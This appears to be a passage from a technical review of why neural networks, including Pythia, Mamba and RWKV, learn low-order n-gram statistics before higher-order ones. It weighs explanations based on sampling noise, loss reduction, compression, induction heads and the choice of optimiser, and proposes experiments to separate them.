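*Sliding down the stairs* offers a reason why natural data may be easier. Each input in its artificial data contains a random amount of a second-order direction and a random amount of a higher-order direction. If these amounts, called latent variables, are independent, finding the first direction doesn't help a neuron find the second. If they are positively correlated, the neuron can find both from about d·(log d)² examples.

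The reason is an extra term in the gradient. Write α_u for the neuron's overlap with the second-order direction and α_v for its overlap with the higher-order one. Near the start of training, α_v changes at a rate of approximately

a·α_u + 4·b·α_v³

where a is zero if the latent variables are independent. With both overlaps at 0.1 and both constants equal to 1, the first term is 0.1 and the second only 0.004. The first term also grows as the neuron learns the second-order direction.

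Making the latent variables correlated brought the start of higher-order learning in a two-layer network forward from more than a million steps to about 10,000, and removed the long plateaus. But the correlation also makes the higher-order direction visible in the covariance, so the network might just have been learning more second-order structure. *Sliding down the stairs* checked this by testing the network on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. The network's loss on the real data separated from its loss on the Gaussian data after about 10,000 steps, so it was already using higher-order information by then.

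*Sliding down the stairs* discusses a related result by Abbé and colleagues for functions of ±1 inputs. They found that two-layer networks can learn some functions of a few inputs from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. The function must have a "staircase" structure, in which each new term adds at most one new input to those in earlier terms. The toy rule 0.3·x2 + 0.2·x1·x2 is a staircase because x1 is the only new input once the network has learned x2. The term 0.2·x1·x2 alone is not a staircase, because the network would have to find both inputs at once.

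If natural text has enough of this structure, learning pairs first may help make triples learnable in a reasonable time. Neither the staircase result nor the work on latent variables tests this on text, and learning a lower order doesn't always help. In the Markov-chain task from *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, learning in-context unigrams delayed learning in-context bigrams.

### Can training separate the effects of data and steps?

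The sampling account and the optimisation accounts make different predictions when a network trains repeatedly on a small dataset. More passes through the data can't help if sampling noise hides a correlation in it, but they should eventually be enough if the network is only slow to build the correlation into its weights.

Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on fixed datasets of different sizes, and stopped each run when the loss on unseen data levelled off or began to rise. With medium-sized datasets, the models generated strings that obeyed the grammar's low-level rules but broke its high-level ones. This suggests that the models lacked data rather than training time, since further training had stopped improving their loss on unseen data. The evidence isn't quite conclusive, because a network might still learn the missing rules if it trained far beyond that point.

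In single-pass training with a fixed batch size, the number of examples is proportional to the number of steps, which makes the two accounts harder to separate. Favero and colleagues found the same order of learning with fresh examples as with fixed training sets, so the order alone doesn't favour either account.

The relationship between learning time and a correlation's strength c might help show whether sampling noise limits learning. If it does, learning time should be proportional to 1/c², whereas a weight that grows at a rate c takes a time proportional to 1/c. Luo and colleagues found roughly the first relationship in pretraining, where each further level of the grammar multiplied the learning time by m, the number of rules per symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on sentences from a reduced grammar, in which each symbol kept only some of its rules. The time the models took to stop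 using the deleted rules was roughly proportional to 1/c, so each level multiplied it only by the square root of the number of rules kept. Luo and colleagues think the main difference is that fine-tuning reuses representations the network has already built. They also say that their argument for the 1/c rule is justified only at the lowest level.

A learning time proportional to 1/c² can arise without sampling noise, so it doesn't prove that noise is responsible. In the simplified two-layer model of Rende and colleagues, which uses exact averages and so has no sampling noise, the first layer's weights grow at a rate proportional to the product of two correlations. Halving both correlations would make the weights take about four times as long to grow.

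A more direct test would change only the batch size, keeping the learning rate and everything else fixed. If sampling noise limits how fast the model learns, larger batches should reduce the steps needed to learn each order, especially for the weakest correlations. If the average gradient is the limit, the number of steps should hardly change. The comparison by Michaelov and colleagues is a rougher test, and it gives little support to the idea that sampling noise alone limits learning speed, because the runs with smaller batches generally didn't need more steps.

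Pythia isn't short of data on common phrases. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that "of the" makes up 0.75 percent of adjacent pairs. It then occurs about 15,000 times in Pythia's first batch of 2 million tokens, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 1 percent. A phrase that makes up one in 10,000 three-token sequences occurs about 200 times, which gives an error of about 7 percent. Both are easy to detect after one training step, yet Pythia's predictions on bigram text don't come closest to a bigram model's until around steps 64 to 256. Even with enough data, noise could slow learning in the weights that combine tokens, whose first gradients are very small.

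By contrast, a rare phrase that occurs once in 10 billion tokens appears only about 30 times in the whole training run, and most of those occurrences come long after the first 1,000 steps. Sampling noise therefore better explains why models keep learning rare combinations late in training than why they learn common pairs before common triples at the start.

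## Is interaction order the cause, or something that goes with it?

In natural text, low-order patterns are usually more common than higher-order ones, and learning them usually lowers the loss more. A network that learned whatever lowered the loss most would therefore learn pairs before triples, even if the number of tokens in a pattern made no difference. To find out whether order itself matters, researchers have to vary it while holding frequency and loss reduction fixed, or vary those while holding order fixed.

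Part of the overlap is unavoidable because a combination of tokens can never be more common than the smaller combinations inside it. For example, every occurrence of "one of the" contains an occurrence of "of the". But this limit applies only between a combination and its own parts. "One of the" is far more common than "carbonic acid", so researchers can compare common triples with rare pairs.

How much a pattern lowers the average loss also depends on how much it improves each prediction. A pair that helps at one position in 1,000 and lowers the loss there by 2 bits reduces the average loss by 0.002 bits. A triple that helps at one position in 100,000 and lowers the loss there by 5 bits reduces the average loss by 0.00005 bits, which is 40 times less.

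### Swapping the strengths in the toy language

The toy language has a pair term, 0.3·x2, and a triple term, 0.2·x1·x2. Both x2 and the product x1·x2 are +1 half the time, so the two patterns are equally common. Swapping the coefficients changes only the size of each pattern's effect.

| Language | Unigram loss | Bigram loss | Trigram loss | Saved by the pair | Then saved by the triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
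| Original (pair 0.3, triple 0.2) | 0.881 | 0.801 | 0.756 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| Swapped (pair 0.2, triple 0.3) | 0.881 | 0.846 | 0.756 | 0.035 | 0.090 |

In the swapped language, the pair is still a second-order interaction and the triple a third-order one, but learning the triple now saves more than twice as many bits as learning the pair. If loss reduction alone determined the learning order, a network would learn the triple first, but the pair's direct path to the output still favours learning the pair first.

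Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often. If so, interaction order may not be what causes models to learn some patterns before others. "Disproportionately" matters because the first gradients depend on the difference between a pattern's frequency and what the model already predicts, and that difference reflects both the pattern's frequency and its strength.

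### The same fact with shallow or deep evidence

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, studied both real pretraining runs and artificial languages. For the real runs, he measured how strongly the unigram, bigram and trigram counts in the corpus favoured the right answer for each fact over a paired alternative. He used these counts to predict when Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights would settle on the right answer. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in training steps. For the largest model, this was hardly better than predicting the same time for every fact.

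In the two smaller models, the best predictor relied more on trigram counts as training went on, which is consistent with models learning lower-order interactions first. But frequency, strength and order all vary from fact to fact in a real corpus, so we can't tell from the forecast which of them is responsible. Biderman and colleagues similarly point out that a curve that fits past runs can forecast a property without explaining it.

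Picozzi therefore trained models on an artificial language and randomly assigned each fact to one of five evidence depths. A fact's evidence depth is the lowest level of statistics that distinguishes the right answer from the alternative. Statistics below that level favour neither answer, and the full difference is present from that level on. The 225 facts rotated through the five depths in parallel training runs, which started from identical weights and used identical streams of batches. Picozzi repeated the whole comparison with 12 random seeds.

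Picozzi counted a fact as learned once the model's preference for the right answer passed a threshold and stayed above it, then compared how many steps the models took to learn the first 10 to 20 percent of the facts at each depth. Facts with the deepest evidence took about 4.3 times as many steps as facts with the shallowest (95 percent interval, 3.5 to 5.3), and about 2.6 times as many as facts at the middle depth. These ratios may not hold for the facts that the models learned later.

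The delay affected only the lasting preference. The relative probabilities of the two answers began to change just as early for deep evidence as for shallow evidence. But that change could be towards either answer, so it doesn't show that the models had begun to use the deep evidence.

A second experiment tested whether the delay depended on the model or the language. Picozzi trained four-layer models in the style of GPT-2, GPT-NeoX and Llama on two other artificial languages. One involves copying from a distant reference, and the other uses the parity of four cues (whether an odd or even number of them have a given value). Each run had a partner in which matched facts swapped shallow and deep evidence. The number of exposures, the sequence length and the overall mixture of shallow and deep facts stayed the same. The table shows the ratio of the steps the deep facts took to the steps the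 shallow facts took.

| Model style | Distant copying | Four-cue parity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-NeoX | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The average delay was positive for every seed in every combination of model and language. Picozzi also ran control comparisons that kept the depth the same or shuffled the "shallow" and "deep" labels. None showed a clear effect.

Each fact appeared equally often with shallow and deep evidence, so the frequency of the fact can't explain the delay. The evidence itself may not repeat equally often, though, and that could explain it. Four two-valued cues have 16 combinations, so if all are equally likely, a particular combination appears an eighth as often as a particular value of one cue. A network that memorised the combinations one by one would see fewer repetitions of each.

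Evidence depth also differs from interaction order. A skip-gram that reaches three places back counts as deep evidence but involves only two tokens, so the delay for distant copying may come partly from distance. Parity is more informative about order. If four cues are independent coin flips, any three give no information about the parity of all four, so an answer that depends on the parity is part of a five-token interaction. The delay was about a third longer for parity than for copying on average, although the difference wasn't clear in the GPT-2-style models.

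Picozzi also proves that depth alone can't determine the learning order for every possible learner. Suppose learning time is the amount of change a fact requires divided by the rate of change, and that a shallow fact and a deep fact each require one unit. A learner with rates of 2 for the shallow fact and 1 for the deep one learns the shallow fact first, and swapping the rates reverses the order. The experiments show that deep evidence slows learning in three kinds of transformer, but they don't show whether the cause is attention, gradient descent or something else these models share. Running them on Mamba and RWKV would help narrow down the cause.

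### Training without the low-order differences

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, instead removed low-order statistics from the training data. They worked with images, where the mean of a class corresponds to pair information in next-token prediction. The LEACE method gives every class the same mean while changing the images as little as possible, so no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the image. A new method, QLEACE, also gives every class the same covariance matrix, so no quadratic classifier can do better either.

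Quirke and Belrose measured learning speed by the area under a curve that plots the loss on unseen images against the amount of training data. A larger area means slower learning. The table gives this area for CIFAR-10 images with normalised pixel values. "Optimised images" are images they adjusted directly by gradient descent until the classes had nearly the same means and covariances.

| Network | Original images | Equal means (LEACE) | Optimised images | Equal means and covariances (QLEACE) |
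|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2, a vision transformer | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

Equalising the means increased the area by 19 percent for the multilayer perceptron, 17 percent for LeNet and 10 percent for Swin. The increase for ConvNeXt was 2 percent, which is less than the reported uncertainty. Quirke and Belrose describe the effect of LEACE as consistent across networks and datasets, and making the networks wider didn't remove it.

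The slowdown confirms that networks use differences between class means, but it doesn't explain why they use them first. Removing useful information of any order should make learning harder. The networks still learned, however, so they could use higher-order statistics without first learning the class means. Low-order learning therefore isn't a necessary first step, at least for images.

With QLEACE, the loss of the two more advanced networks stayed high for about 16 epochs (passes through the data), higher than with LEACE. It then fell sharply and, surprisingly, ended up lower than on the original images. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring". It also happened in two- and three-layer perceptrons on another image dataset, CIFARNet.

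This happens because QLEACE transforms each class differently. Pixel values originally lie between fixed limits, so the possible images fill a box with one dimension per pixel value. QLEACE stretches and tilts this box differently for each class, so a network that can detect the new shape can infer the label. Equalising the low-order statistics therefore added class information to the higher-order ones.

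This accident is evidence that loss reduction isn't the whole explanation. The added signal was present throughout the training data, and using it brought the loss lower than the networks ever got on the original images. If networks first learned whichever pattern reduced the loss most, they should have learned this one early. This doesn't show that interaction order caused the delay, because the shape of a high-dimensional box may be hard to detect for other reasons.

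Quirke and Belrose also tried equalising the class means and then removing the directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. This removal transforms every image in the same way, so it can't add information about the label. Yet in most cases, learning was faster than when they equalised the means alone. They suspect that the change improves learning by acting as a form of data augmentation. Experiments that remove statistics can therefore affect learning speed in ways unrelated to interaction order.

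### When a complex pattern is worth its cost

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that what a network learns depends on both loss reduction and complexity. They compare the network to an ideal compression program that encodes the labels in its training data. The compressed file has to include a description of the model as well as the labels encoded with it. For N examples, the best model p is the one that minimises

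L(p) + N·D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example compared with the true probabilities. A complex model replaces a simple one when N is greater than

(L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

At that point, the bits it saves on the data have repaid its longer description.

The toy language shows what this predicts. Suppose the pair rule takes 10 bits to describe, and the triple rule takes either 15 or 30. (These costs are made up.) Each rule enters the best model after roughly the following number of texts:

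| Language | Cost of the triple | Pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 bits | 125 | 332 |
| Swapped | 15 bits | 221 | 188 |
| Swapped | 30 bits | 287 | 332 |

The compression account predicts that, in the swapped language, the model learns the triple first if it has a short description and second if it has a long one. The account can therefore fit either result unless researchers measure the description lengths independently.

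That is difficult because description length depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that a learning algorithm can have prior knowledge built in, which shortens the descriptions of some models. They estimate description length with prequential coding, which is based on how quickly a learner's predictions improve as it receives more data. If the direct path in a transformer makes pairs easy to learn, this method will give pairs a short description length. The account may then predict the right order without explaining why pairs have short descriptions.

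To test their theory, Marty and colleagues used images of handwritten digits with two extra clues to the label: the digit's colour and a small watermark from a bank of K patterns. They could change how reliable each clue was and, by changing K, how much a network had to memorise to use the watermarks. As the training set grew, the networks switched between features in the same sequence as the ideal compressor.

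This is good evidence that both reliability and complexity matter, but complexity is confounded with frequency because each watermark appears less often in a larger bank. Memorising more watermarks is also different from combining more tokens. The theory compares networks trained on different amounts of data, so applying it to successive steps of one pretraining run requires a further assumption.

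### Broad categories before narrow ones

Another possibility is that models learn broad patterns before specific ones, regardless of interaction order. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) tested this with an artificial grammar in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*. Every sentence contains one token from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. An unrelated filler token at the start or end keeps the model from relying on fixed positions.

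The grammar has three levels. At the broadest level, any Q token can follow a P token. At the middle level, N, P and Q are each split into two halves, and a sentence has to use matching halves. At the local level, P and Q are each split into four quarters, and each quarter of P is paired with one quarter of Q. A model that has learned all three levels can narrow the Q token to 10 possibilities instead of 40.

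The researchers trained 100 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, and measured how much probability each model gave to each group of Q tokens. On average, the models learned the broad category first, then the correct half, then the correct quarter. In one model after 15,000 steps, the 40 most likely tokens were all Q tokens, but the correct quarter was mixed in with the rest, and the model ranked some impossible continuations above possible ones. The models learned the groups in the same order when the researchers rearranged M, N and P.

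Interaction order can't explain why the models learned the three levels in this sequence, because all three are pair interactions. At each level, the P token alone determines the right group of Q tokens.

However, loss reduction can explain this order. Knowing the broad category reduces the loss by just over 2 bits each time the model predicts N, P or Q. The middle level reduces it by 1 bit each for P and Q, and the local level by 1 bit for Q only. Because the broader patterns also reduce the loss more, the experiment can't show which of the two properties led the models to learn them first. The models' token vectors also had only four coordinates, which may have made fine distinctions unusually hard to learn.

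*Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment. Each sequence contains a three-token structure, BAA or ABA, where A and B are categories of 20 tokens each. A token from category M accompanies BAA, and one from category N accompanies ABA. Both structures have two As and one B, so counting which tokens occur in the same sequence can't distinguish M from N. A BERT-style model separated A from B after about 4,000 steps, and M from N after about 39,200. In a control language where both M and N accompanied ABA, a model did not separate them even with 15 times as much training.

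The researchers conclude that the model first learns a structure and then treats it as a unit with its own typical contexts. That would be a clear case of low-order learning leading to higher-order learning. But pairs do distinguish M from N when position is taken into account. The M token can be anywhere outside the structure, and in about a fifth of the BAA sequences it comes directly before the B, where an N token never appears. The model could therefore have started to separate the two categories by learning an adjacent pair, which would also explain why it failed on the control language. Each of these sequences also has three structure tokens to predict but only one M or N, so the model had more practice with the structures.

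### A test that would separate the explanations

The missing experiment would vary interaction order in a language model while keeping frequency and loss reduction fixed. One way to do this is to insert short artificial patterns into an ordinary pretraining corpus. Each pattern would have two cue tokens followed by an answer token, and each token would take one of two equally likely values, coded as +1 and −1. In a pair pattern, the answer would match the first cue 75 percent of the time, and the second cue would be irrelevant. In a triple pattern, the answer would match the product of the two cues 75 percent of the time.

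Learning either the pair or the triple would save 0.189 bits per answer. Both patterns would appear equally often, and the most distant useful token in each would be two places back. Neither cue in the triple would help on its own, so the network couldn't learn part of the triple as a pair. The two patterns would use different tokens, randomly assigned to the pair or the triple as in Picozzi's design, to prevent the choice of tokens from affecting the result.

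A second version would make the triple more valuable by raising its match rate to 90 percent, which would save 0.531 bits per answer. The explanations would then predict different results:

| What determines the order | Equal payoff | More valuable triple |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency or loss reduction | Both at the same time | Triple first |
| Sampling noise | Both at nearly the same time | Triple first |
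| Direct paths before products of weights | Pair first | Pair first |
| Compression | The cheaper one to describe first | Depends on the measured costs |

Repetition remains a possible confound, because the pair has two relevant cue values and the triple has four relevant combinations, so each combination appears half as often. A third version of the corpus could include twice as many examples of the triple to make the repetitions equal. If the model still learned the pair first, fewer repetitions could not explain the delay for triples. Training Mamba and RWKV on the same text would then show whether that delay depends on attention.

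## Which observed changes do the theories fail to predict?

### Loss on n-gram text falls twice

The explanations of the learning order all describe a progression from simple statistics to more complex ones. Pythia's loss on unigram and bigram text fits that description only until about step 1,000, first falling and then rising. It then falls again, and Belrose and colleagues report that it ends up lower than before.

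A model that only moved from bigrams to trigrams to 4-grams couldn't produce this second fall. In the toy language, the bigram predictor has a loss of 0.801 bits on bigram text. The trigram predictor has a loss of 0.852 bits because it also uses a token that is noise in that text. To get back to 0.801, the model would have to stop using that token on bigram text but keep using it on real text, where it lowers the loss by 0.045 bits. So it would have to infer from the context which kind of text it has been given.

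It can do this only gradually. Suppose a predictor reads a long series of three-token texts, all drawn either from the full language or from a version with only the pairs. If the source is the pair-only version, each text adds 0.051 bits of evidence for it on average, the difference between the two losses. Starting from even odds, the predictor needs about 130 texts to reach odds of 100 to 1. Its loss therefore starts above 0.801 bits and falls towards that value over the series.

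Belrose and colleagues looked for such a slope in Pythia-12B, the largest model, by averaging the loss at each position in the generated sequences at six checkpoints. Early in training, the loss was the same at all positions, apart from a rise over the first few tokens. The first token of unigram text looks just like the first token of real text, so context can't yet mislead the model. By step 1,000, the loss on unigram text fell somewhat along the sequence, and after step 8,000 it fell more steeply. On bigram text, the slope appeared only after step 8,000.

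In-context learning fits the second fall in loss better on unigram text than on bigram text, where the average loss starts falling again thousands of steps before the slope across positions appears. During those steps, the model may have learned to rely less on long contexts it has rarely seen, which would lower the loss at every position without producing a slope. Belrose and colleagues present in-context learning as a hypothesis and describe the evidence as correlational. A more direct test would be to show a late checkpoint only the last few tokens of the bigram text. If in-context learning caused the second fall, the loss should rise again.

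The slope doesn't show what the model learns from the context, either. The model might count pairs as it reads, but a sequence of about 2,000 tokens is a poor source of bigram statistics, because a token that makes up 0.1 percent of the text occurs only about twice. It would predict much better by recognising the kind of text and using statistics stored in its weights. A small transformer that Gibson and colleagues trained on a limited set of Markov chains did something similar. Its second attention layer averaged vectors that encoded neighbouring pairs, and the average identified the chain. When the researchers copied this average from one sequence into another, the model predicted the next token using the probabilities of the first sequence's chain.

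This ability doesn't fit an account in which models learn corpus statistics in order of increasing complexity. A rule that depends on whether the last few hundred tokens look like real text is, formally, an interaction of very high order. Yet Pythia-12B has some of this ability by step 1,000, while it is still learning short phrases. Bigram text also doesn't occur in the Pile, so improvement on it can't come only from learning the next most complex statistic of the training data.

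The first fall and rise still seem to support the distributional simplicity bias, which concerns the statistics a network uses first. But the second fall weakens one of the tests for the bias. Good performance on text without higher-order structure was supposed to show that a network uses only low-order statistics. Late in training, Pythia does well on bigram text while using far more than bigrams on real text, so the test is informative only before in-context learning develops.

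The smaller Pythia models then get worse again. The larger models' loss on unigram text may also rise slightly, but the rise is within the margin of error. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the smaller models forget low-order statistics as they learn more sophisticated features, whereas larger models have enough capacity for both. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models end up further from unigram and bigram predictions on real sentences. This is compatible with Belrose and colleagues' suggestion if the larger models keep the low-order statistics but use them only where they suit the text. None of the accounts of the learning order covers what a network forgets.

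### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism for in-context learning is the induction head, which copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that these heads are the main source of in-context learning in language models. They found the heads in models of every size with at least two layers, usually after 1 to 3 billion tokens of training. However, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a 2025 study in which a different set of heads handled learning from a few worked examples, and another that found induction heads after as few as 64 million tokens.

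Aoyama and colleagues wanted to know what sets the date. They trained GPT-2 models on 1 billion tokens of web text, varying the number of sequences in each batch and the length of each sequence. To detect induction heads, they fed the models a random string of up to 50 tokens twice in a row. They then measured how much attention each token in the second copy paid to the token that had followed it in the first. The number of training steps before this attention started to rise was approximately

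steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. The formula leaves out model size because size made no significant difference. Its predictions, converted into tokens, correlated at 0.986 with the observed dates, for models from 50 million to 7 billion weights.

Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula predicts that the first induction heads form near step 390, when Pythia's loss on bigram text is still rising. Copying may even contribute to the rise. It helps in real text because a phrase that has appeared once is much more likely than usual to appear again. In bigram text, however, an earlier "carbonic acid" doesn't make "acid" any more likely to follow the next "carbonic". Induction heads may be necessary for the second fall, but their formation isn't enough to cause it.

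The data also had to contain enough repetition. No induction heads formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. When Aoyama and colleagues reduced the share of sequences with repeated bigrams but kept the batch and sequence size fixed, the heads were weaker but didn't form significantly later. At the lowest share they tried, the heads didn't form. The order of a statistic in the corpus therefore isn't enough to predict whether a model will learn an in-context version of it.

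The local learning coefficient, λ, also fell unexpectedly in the small model that Hoogland and colleagues trained on the Pile. The fall came between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as some first-layer heads were learning to attend to the previous token. λ measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Near a minimum, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^λ. A smaller λ means that the weights can change in more ways without affecting the loss, so the model is simpler in this sense.

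In the theory of near-stationary points, each new solution is more complex than the last, and Hoogland and colleagues say that current theories don't account for the fall. A partial reply comes from Bayesian statistics, which favours weights that minimise

n·loss + λ·log n

for n examples. A simpler solution with the same loss is therefore better. With a million examples, lowering λ by 1 is worth as much as lowering the loss by 0.000014 nats. This explains why simplification can be worthwhile, but it doesn't explain why it happens at this point in training, and gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference.

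### Nobody can calculate the dates

None of the derivations gives the step at which a real model moves from one order to the next. The theorem of Im and colleagues comes closest, since it describes the weights after a stated number of steps. It holds for at most

(1/η)·min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L))

steps, where η is the learning rate, T is the sequence length and L is the number of layers. It also requires η to be at least 1/T and L to be at most √T/4. With Pythia's 2,048 tokens, this limits the theorem to 11 layers. Only the smallest Pythia models, which have six, are shallow enough, and for them the longest possible window is 28 steps. Their loss on bigram text reaches its minimum between steps 64 and 256.

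The gap is much larger than those step counts suggest. The number of steps times the learning rate gives the equivalent time under gradient flow, which here is at most 0.014 units. Suppose a model starts from a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens and has to learn, using only an output bias, that "the" makes up 5 percent of the text. The logit for "the" has to rise by about 7.8 relative to that of an average token, at a rate of about 0.05 per unit of time. This takes more than 150 units, over 10,000 times longer than the period the theorem covers.

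The pattern described by the theorem may hold beyond the range its proof covers. In experiments by Im and colleagues, the learned weights stayed close to the predicted ones for thousands of steps. But the theorem would still need an equation for how training proceeds after the model's predictions have changed, because those changes determine when the next order of interactions becomes dominant.

Other theories depend on information that nobody can supply in advance. Cagnetta and Wyart's theory requires the grammar rules of English, and the theory by Ren and colleagues requires the noise level at each point in training.

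Gibson and colleagues predict how the duration of the in-context unigram pause depends on sequence length. When every position counts towards the loss, as in ordinary pretraining, the number of steps should grow roughly as 2N/(log N)² for sequences of N tokens. Going from 256 to 1,024 tokens should therefore delay the induction head by a factor of about 2.6. In the web-text runs of Aoyama and colleagues, however, the induction head appeared sooner with longer sequences. Their formula implies that the same increase cuts the number of steps by 58 percent.

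Each batch of longer sequences also contains more text, which may explain part of the difference. The kind of text probably matters too. In the theory, the gradient that ends the pause shrinks in long sequences because their statistics are closer to the average, while long documents contain more repeated phrases to copy. The derivation may well be correct for Markov chains, but it can't be used to predict when induction heads form in a language model.

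In the fit, the number of training steps before induction heads form scales as batch size to the power −0.37, so doubling the batch cuts the steps by 23 percent and increases the total text needed by 55 percent. Doubling the batch would halve the steps if sampling noise were the only cause of the delay, and would leave them unchanged if the only cause were a slow average gradient. Induction heads seem to depend on both, so an explanation that relies on only one will mispredict when they form. It is unknown whether the same exponent applies to the move from unigrams to bigrams.

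Even the relative timing of changes varies between models. In Hoogland and colleagues' small model, induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, at least nine times the step at which the model best matched bigram predictions. In Pythia, the formula gives a step only 1.5 to 6 times that of the lowest loss on bigram text. The measures differ, but even a theory that predicted only the ratio between two dates would have to explain such a large difference.

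### Attention can't be the whole cause

Mamba and RWKV go through nearly the same n-gram phases as transformers. This suggests that the accounts of Im et al., Varre et al. and Rende et al. are incomplete, since all three rely on attention.

The best reply is the more general rule that the first weights to change are those that directly affect the prediction. But nobody has yet used the first gradients to derive how the weights grow in Mamba or RWKV, so only an analogy with the transformer calculation supports the rule for those models.

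The predictions of the different architectures also stayed similar after induction heads should have formed. Michaelov and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences, each with 1,024 tokens, and for those settings the formula of Aoyama and colleagues puts the first induction heads near step 780. The runs continued to step 4,000, and the correlations between architectures stayed just as high. Either Mamba and RWKV learned to copy at about the same time as the transformers did, or copying had little effect on the test results.

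The second possibility is quite likely. Michaelov and colleagues tested the models on words in single sentences, where phrases seldom repeat. Their comparison supports a shared order for corpus n-grams, but it can't show whether the three architectures share the second fall on n-gram text. Since the checkpoints are public, researchers could score all three on the same unigram and bigram text. If Mamba and RWKV also showed a second fall, attention would not be necessary for it.

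### The order may depend on the optimiser

Most of the derivations assume plain gradient descent, but Pythia was trained with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. This undermines the explanation based on products of weights. In the u·v example, where both weights start at 0.001, Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and no sampling noise would move each weight by about 0.001 per step, however small the gradient was. A second such pair with a stronger signal would grow at the same rate.

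With real batches, noise brings some of the difference back. Random gradients partly cancel from step to step, so Adam moves weights with noisy gradients more slowly. The signal in u's gradient and the noise from the same pattern are both proportional to v, so v cancels in their ratio. In this simple case, Adam therefore removes the delay caused by small starting weights, but a pattern with a weak signal relative to its noise still grows slowly. In a full network, other patterns also add noise to the same weights, and small transformers trained with Adam still pause between learning one order and the next. The calculation shows that rates derived for gradient descent needn't apply to Pythia, but not that the delay disappears in practice.

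Muon, a newer optimiser, departs further from the theory. Its updates aim to set all the singular values of a weight matrix's gradient to 1, so that strong and weak patterns change the matrix equally. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which sets them to exactly 1. It proves results for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, and for a form of attention without the softmax.

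In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, gradient flow learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first. Before learning each one, it passes near a saddle, a stationary point that isn't a minimum, and escaping takes time proportional to 1/s for a pattern of strength s. Spectral gradient flow avoids these saddles and learns all the patterns at the same speed, so the weaker ones finish sooner, in time proportional to √s.

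The u·v example shows where the square root comes from. If u and v both grow from near zero at a constant rate of 1, their product after time t is t². It reaches s when t = √s. For the toy language's final coefficients of 0.3 for the pair and 0.2 for the triple, this gives:

| Update rule | Pair | Triple | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow: time for u and v to reach 1 | 46 | 69 | Pair |
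| Spectral update: time for u·v to reach its final value | 0.55 | 0.45 | Triple |

The time units differ between the rows, so only the order within each row is meaningful. The example assumes that both terms must be built as products, which removes the pair's advantage of a direct path. It also goes beyond the theorem, because a linear network can't compute x1·x2.

In linear attention, gradient flow learns one head at a time, while spectral gradient flow learns all the heads together. A feature's strength, λ, is its variance in the data (this λ is unrelated to the local learning coefficient). Gradient flow from small starting weights learns a feature in time roughly proportional to 1/λ², and spectral gradient flow in time roughly proportional to 1/λ^(1/3). A feature one-eighth as strong therefore takes about 64 times as long to learn under gradient flow, but only about twice as long under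 spectral gradient flow.

Dragutinović and colleagues also found that learning everything at once can make a model generalize worse, at least in a small counting task. They trained two-layer transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. A model trained with stochastic gradient descent could also count in steps of −2, almost as well as in steps of 2, but a model trained with Muon did badly. Showing the Muon model its training data in a planned order didn't help, but controlling the order in which its weights learned did.

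Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) seems to change the order much less. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* analyses it in the same kind of linear attention. Under a mild condition, SAM keeps all the stationary points that gradient descent has and adds no new ones. The last-layer weight v for a feature of strength λ initially grows at the following rates:

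- Gradient descent: dv/dt = λ²·v²
- SAM: dv/dt = λ²·v·(v − a)

Here a is a small constant that depends on how far SAM shifts the weights. SAM slows the learning of every feature and makes the learning times more even, but the difference can be very small. With strengths of 1 and 2, a starting weight of 0.1 and a = 0.05, the weaker feature takes 4.12 times as long to learn as the stronger one with gradient descent and 4.09 times as long with SAM. (Here the time constant is 1, and a feature counts as learned when v reaches λ^(−1/3).) The paper's simulated loss curves also have more evenly spaced drops with SAM, so the effect may be larger outside the early period that the equations describe.

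Neither study measured n-gram order during language-model pretraining. Dragutinović and colleagues used small models and artificial tasks. The language-model experiments in the SAM paper fine-tune pretrained models on mathematics problems, mostly to test whether repeating the harder examples can reproduce SAM's benefits with less computation. According to Dragutinović and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 was already trained with Muon, so whether its order of learning resembles Pythia's matters in practice as well as in theory. Repeating the runs of Michaelov and colleagues with Muon would help answer that question. If spectral updates weaken the preference for low orders in real language models, the correlations with bigram and trigram predictions should peak closer together.

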